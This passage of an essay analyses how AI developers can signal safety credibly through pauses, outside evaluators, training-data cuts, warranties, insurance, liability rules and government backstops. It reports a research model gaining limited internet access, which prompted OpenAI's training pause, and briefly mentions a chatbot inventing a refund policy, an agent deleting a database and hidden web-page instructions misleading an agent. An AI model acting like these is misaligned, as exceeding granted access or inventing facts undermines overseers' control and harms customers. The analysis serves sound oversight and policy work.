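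It also matters how a threshold is interpreted, as when Anthropic and METR differed over the early-warning threshold for automated research. Reasonable people may disagree in such cases, but a company interpreting its own threshold usually has a financial reason to favor the less costly reading. A framework is a better signal if an outsider decides whether the developer has crossed a threshold and the developer cannot change the rule just before that decision.

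### What OpenAI's pause reveals

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). The pause must have put the company at some disadvantage to rivals that kept going. Whether it is a sign of safety depends on how the public would otherwise have learned about the incident.

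Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of such an incident in a year and an 80% chance of pausing after one, while a careless developer has a 60% chance of an incident and only a 30% chance of pausing. The chance of seeing a pause is then 16% with the careful developer and 18% with the careless one, so a pause by itself is hardly evidence either way. But if the incident would have become public anyway, only the response is informative, and the careful developer is about 2.7 times as likely to pause (80% against 30%).

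A careless developer might also pause because the incident frightened its own staff or customers, rather than because it cares more about outsiders. Its later actions may be easier to judge. OpenAI states that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. An embedded evaluator could give that order without warning and time how long the output takes to stop. A careless developer would find it harder to pass that test than to announce another pause.

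### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The change may make attacks somewhat harder, which is worthwhile whether or not it signals anything. It matters more for Moonshot than for a company that runs its model on its own computers, because Moonshot later let anyone download the model and can't screen what people who download it ask. But those people could train the model further on cyberattack material, which might restore some of the lost ability.

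The sacrifice is weaker as a signal. Removing the material would lower a careless developer's score by about as much as a careful one's, and both would lose customers who want the model for legitimate security work. Only a developer that hoped to sell to attackers would lose more. The sacrifice therefore suggests that Moonshot does not want that business, but not that it monitors its models well or would handle an incident responsibly. Anyone with the model can check the 81%, but outsiders would need access to the stronger version Moonshot gave up to confirm its 90.5%.

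### Admitting an evaluator as a signal

Admitting an evaluator that can publish a bad result is more plausibly a costly signal. Suppose admitting one brings a developer $300 million in business, and a bad report costs it $1 billion. If the evaluator would find a serious problem at 10% of careful developers and 60% of careless ones, the expected cost is $100 million for a careful developer and $600 million for a careless one, so only the careful developer gains by admitting the evaluator.

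If the developer can redact so much that a bad report costs it only $400 million, the expected costs fall to $40 million and $240 million. Even the careless developer then gains, provided customers still give it the same credit. Much of the evaluation's value as a signal therefore depends on the right to publish the main conclusion, which METR had in November. It also depends on the right to finish, because a developer that expects a bad report could end the arrangement first, unless it has agreed to a fixed term or to let the evaluator publish what it has found so far.

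## Judging warranties, insurance and liability for AI harm

A developer can also back a safety claim by promising to pay if its AI system causes harm. As with security warranties, buyers can learn from the promise only if it would cost a careless developer much more than a careful one. This condition is achievable for small, frequent errors but very hard to meet for rare disasters.

### How large the payout has to be

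A developer could save money by skipping safety work, but more failures would follow. A promise to pay for each failure removes the temptation only if the extra payments would cost more than the work. The payout per failure must therefore exceed the saving divided by the number of extra failures expected in a year. The table uses the security product from the running example and assumed figures for AI.

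| Product | Yearly failures if careful | Yearly failures if careless | Saving from skipping the work | Payout needed per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent that sometimes grants wrong refunds | 1,000 | 4,000 | $100,000 | $33 |
| Security product | 0.02 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $1.25 million |
| AI system that could cause a disaster | 0.0001 | 0.001 | $50 million | $55.6 billion |

The maker of the refund agent could easily promise $50 per error, which would cost it $50,000 a year if it was careful and $200,000 if it was not. Wrong refunds also suit a warranty because each loss is small, the customer can find it in its accounts, and the agent's records usually show what happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure at Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honor.

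Buyers would learn almost nothing from a $1 billion warranty against disaster, because careful and careless developers could both offer it. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.01% for the careful developer and 0.1% for the careless one, the warranty would cost them an average of $100,000 and $1 million a year. A careless developer that had saved $50 million on safety would gladly pay the extra $900,000. Nobody knows the true rates, but the conclusion does not depend on them much. Even if the careless developer's rate were 1%, the payout would have to exceed $5 billion before the warranty cost it more than it had saved.

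### What insurers and developers offer

Insurance for AI errors is sold either as an addition to an existing policy, often with its own low limit, or as a separate policy. Trout and colleagues report that separate policies cover harms such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Some companies also sell narrower guarantees of a system's performance. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re, Armilla and several other sellers of separate policies, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year.

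More sellers arrived in the second half of 2026. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Cowbell began selling a policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor had just raised $10 million, which would cover two $5 million claims, so its customers have reason to ask who else would pay if claims exceeded that.

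These limits are reasonable for ordinary errors. In the disaster example, though, a $50 million policy would change a developer's expected costs by only $45,000 a year.

Developers also offer indemnities directly to customers, promising to cover their losses from a particular cause, such as a copyright claim over something the model wrote. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An unlimited copyright indemnity could be a good signal that the developer expects few successful copyright claims, since customers will know if they are sued. But it doesn't show whether the model resists misuse or behaves well in an emergency.

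The rest of the contract matters as much as the indemnity. A developer may limit its liability for losses the indemnity doesn't cover to the customer's fees, as Accellion tried to do. A customer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $2 million when an agent deletes its database would then recover 3% of its loss.

### The AIUC-1 certificate and its insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, combines insurance with a certificate. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which can take actions such as moving money or changing software. An agent must reach set scores in AIUC's tests, which the company repeats every quarter. An outside auditor also examines the vendor's controls once a year.

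Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports AIUC's claim that safer systems get better insurance terms. If so, the price of a policy would be more informative than the AIUC-1 certificate, because two agents that both passed could still be charged different premiums. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has obtained both a policy and the certificate. AIUC's chief executive presented insurers' willingness to cover such agents as a sign that insurers have confidence in the certificate. A customer should treat that as a seller's claim until it has seen the policy's limit, exclusions and premium.

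Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, so the certificate may not cover the agent a customer uses. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

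The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose it would earn $150,000 a year by certifying and insuring a weak agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000, so AIUC would reject the agent if it had to pay for everything. If it bore only a tenth of the loss, it would expect to pay $50,000 and would profit by approving the agent. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that established insurers back its policies. Such backing makes payment more likely, but it may also reduce AIUC's share of the losses, in which case the insurers have more reason than AIUC to check the tests.

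### Why other insurers exclude AI

Most insurance for AI errors is unintended. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents lay in ordinary policies that did not mention AI. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes, for example, that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

Insurers have begun to close this gap. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. If a manufacturer used a chatbot to draft a safety manual and a worker was then hurt, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied.

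The insurer WR Berkley wrote an even wider exclusion for policies that cover executives and professional mistakes. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

Insurers give several reasons for excluding AI risks from their policies. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that AI can turn an isolated mistake into thousands of identical ones, as when a faulty vision system on a production line approves an entire defective batch. Lyons adds that insurers have few past losses from which to set a price. AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims over generative AI to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard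 exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

Trout and colleagues report that American regulators had approved more than 80% of these AI exclusions by July, but it was not yet clear how many insurers would use them. No leading court case had settled how broadly they apply. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra to cover AI, since a policy that excludes it is less attractive to companies that use it everywhere.

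A blanket exclusion is poor evidence about any particular developer because it applies to careful and careless ones alike. It mainly shows that the insurer does not think it can tell them apart cheaply enough. A refusal would be more informative if the insurer had examined the developer's system and covered competing systems.

### Setting a price without past losses

Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues propose using tests in place of the missing loss records. An insurer would multiply the typical cost of an error by its probability and the amount of use, adjust for the type of system and business, and add a profit margin.

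If an agent handles a million tasks a year and makes a $2,000 mistake in one of every 10,000, the expected annual loss is $200,000. An insurer with a 20% profit margin would charge a premium of $250,000. If tests showed three such mistakes in 10,000 tasks, the premium would be $750,000, and the owner would have a strong reason to fix the agent.

Actual discounts may be too small to have this effect. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% from cyber insurers for customers with excellent security. In the running example, the secure product has a fifth as many breaches as the insecure one, so a fair premium would be 80% lower.

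Past losses would soon be out of date anyway. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a year-old claim comes from agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can.

Even a long record would be of little use for judging the risk of disasters. At the rates used above, ten developers would be only 1.09 times as likely to all go ten years without a disaster if they were all careful as if they were all careless. One customer's single year without a breach is equally weak evidence. Insurers have to rely on the same tests and judgments as everyone else, so a premium for catastrophe cover may not contain much independent information.

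### When one fault causes many claims

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and has less than a 0.2% chance of paying more than $20 million in any one year. But if they all use the same AI model and the losses come from one defect in it, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but that one year would bankrupt an insurer with $20 million in reserve.

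This is a realistic worry, because three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model for now. That would protect insurers but make the insurance less informative. A company that used a model carelessly would pay a higher premium, but the premium would not show whether the model's developer had been careless.

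The exclusion would also lead to arguments over cause. If an agent quotes a false price, the model may have invented it, or the company using the agent may have given the model an old price list. To find out, an investigator might need to run the same request on the model alone and examine every document the agent consulted. Sometimes the cause is something else, such as a web page that contained hidden instructions and has since disappeared. Without detailed records, the company's insurer could blame the developer while the developer blames the company.

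Even when the cause is clear, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about how many incidents occurred. Suppose one faulty dataset leads an AI agent to give 500 clients bad advice that costs them $20,000 each, for a total of $10 million. A policy that pays up to $1 million per incident would pay $1 million if this counts as one incident and might pay all $10 million if it counts as 500. But if the policyholder must cover the first $25,000 of each incident, the policy would pay nothing for 500 incidents of $20,000 each. A buyer can avoid this dispute by asking the insurer to define "incident" before the policy is signed.

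If the developer's contract bars the customer's insurer from suing, as Woods found in many software contracts, the insurer compensates the customer but the developer doesn't pay for its mistake.

### What the law already requires

A developer may have to pay for harm even if it has promised nothing. American courts generally ask whether it was negligent, which depends partly on whether a further precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the disaster example, spending $50 million lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.09 percentage points. By this test, skipping that work would be negligent if the disaster would do more than about $55.6 billion of harm, which is also the payout needed from a warranty.

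The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover new AI software after December 9, though only individuals can claim under it.

Neither California's nor Connecticut's law on private verifiers fully shields certified developers from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues expect that under ordinary American law a certificate will almost never decide a negligence case on its own, although the records from a good audit could help a developer defend itself.

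### Losses larger than the developer can pay

Liability for all harm deters a developer only up to the value of what it owns. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. If an AI-assisted pandemic did as much damage, the careless developer in the example would impose an extra $9 billion a year in expected harm on others. But a developer worth $30 billion would add only $27 million a year to its own expected losses by skipping the safety work, and would save $50 million.

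A warranty would not help. A company that expects the disaster to bankrupt it anyway loses nothing more by promising to pay as well.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) described AI developers as, to an extent, judgment-proof, the legal term for being unable to pay a court award. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) found little evidence of this for the largest developers, because they control enormous assets. It gives more weight to developers racing for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it.

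Both views can be right, depending on the size of the disaster. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for $50 billion of damage, but not for $10 trillion. Its value would also probably collapse after a disaster, so its market value beforehand overstates what victims could collect.

Existing insurance does not fill the gap. Trout notes that policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payment for any single claim.

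### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, but not against routine errors, which customers and courts already punish. Ideally, they would all use one specialized mutual, an insurer that they owned together. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would still bear the risk. American nuclear plants have such a mutual, and its members press each other to be careful because an accident at one would damage them all.

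The premium alone would give a developer little incentive to be careful. For $1 billion of cover, the fair premiums for a careful and a careless developer differ by the same $900,000 as before, while the safety work costs $50 million. Compulsory insurance could still work if the insurer refused to cover a developer that skipped this work, because the developer could not operate without cover. However, an insurer that stands to save only $900,000 a year has little reason to insist on the work if the developer can go to a more lenient competitor. This is a good argument for having a single insurer.

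A mutual would be owned by the developers it is supposed to discipline. They might agree on standards that suit themselves, as members of other industries may when they set their own minimum standards. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to insurers that underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information from courts. Compulsory insurance could also crowd out direct regulation. Even AIUC's chief executive, who sells AI insurance, thinks governments should play a key role in regulating larger-scale risks, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025).

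### Extra damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation for the harm done, when an accident could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money.

Suppose near misses are 100 times as common as disasters, so that a careful developer has a 1% chance of one each year and a careless developer 10%. Damages of about $556 million per near miss would then offset the $50 million saving. A large developer could pay that, but not $55.6 billion.

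Such a penalty would be hard to set, because a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster and how much harm the disaster would have done. Experts could disagree a hundredfold on either question. A developer facing the penalty would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses that outsiders need to learn from. And because only someone who has been harmed can sue, a near miss that hurt nobody might go unpunished.

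Some scholars would instead limit or ban punitive damages to make developers easier to insure. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that if the government could set premiums that accurately reflect each developer's risk, government insurance would be better than Weil's proposal because it would involve less litigation and give clearer guidance about which risks to reduce.

### Government backstops

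Governments already insure against disasters in practice, because they can hardly refuse to help the victims. Supporters of a formal backstop want the government to commit to that help in advance and get something in return, such as safety requirements or a fee.

The American scheme for nuclear accidents is the usual model. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. The scheme has earned the government a modest net income. Trout and colleagues contrast it with the backstop for terrorism insurance created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers suddenly withdrew their cover, grounding aircraft and stopping construction projects until the government stepped in. That program is a plain subsidy, and some evidence suggests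 it has encouraged carelessness.

A government backstop for AI would compensate victims, but it would not necessarily make developers more careful. Even if one developer had to pay the first $13.5 billion of a disaster itself, carelessness would add only about $12 million a year to its expected costs, while saving it $50 million. The government could correct this by charging developers for the share of the risk it covers. For $100 billion of cover, a fair fee would be $10 million a year for the careful developer and $100 million for the careless one. That $90 million difference would exceed the $50 million saved by carelessness.

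But the government could charge those fees only if it knew which developer was careless. It might have information that private insurers lack, such as the results of classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Without reliable evidence, it would have to charge both developers the same $55 million, and the careless one would keep its $50 million saving.
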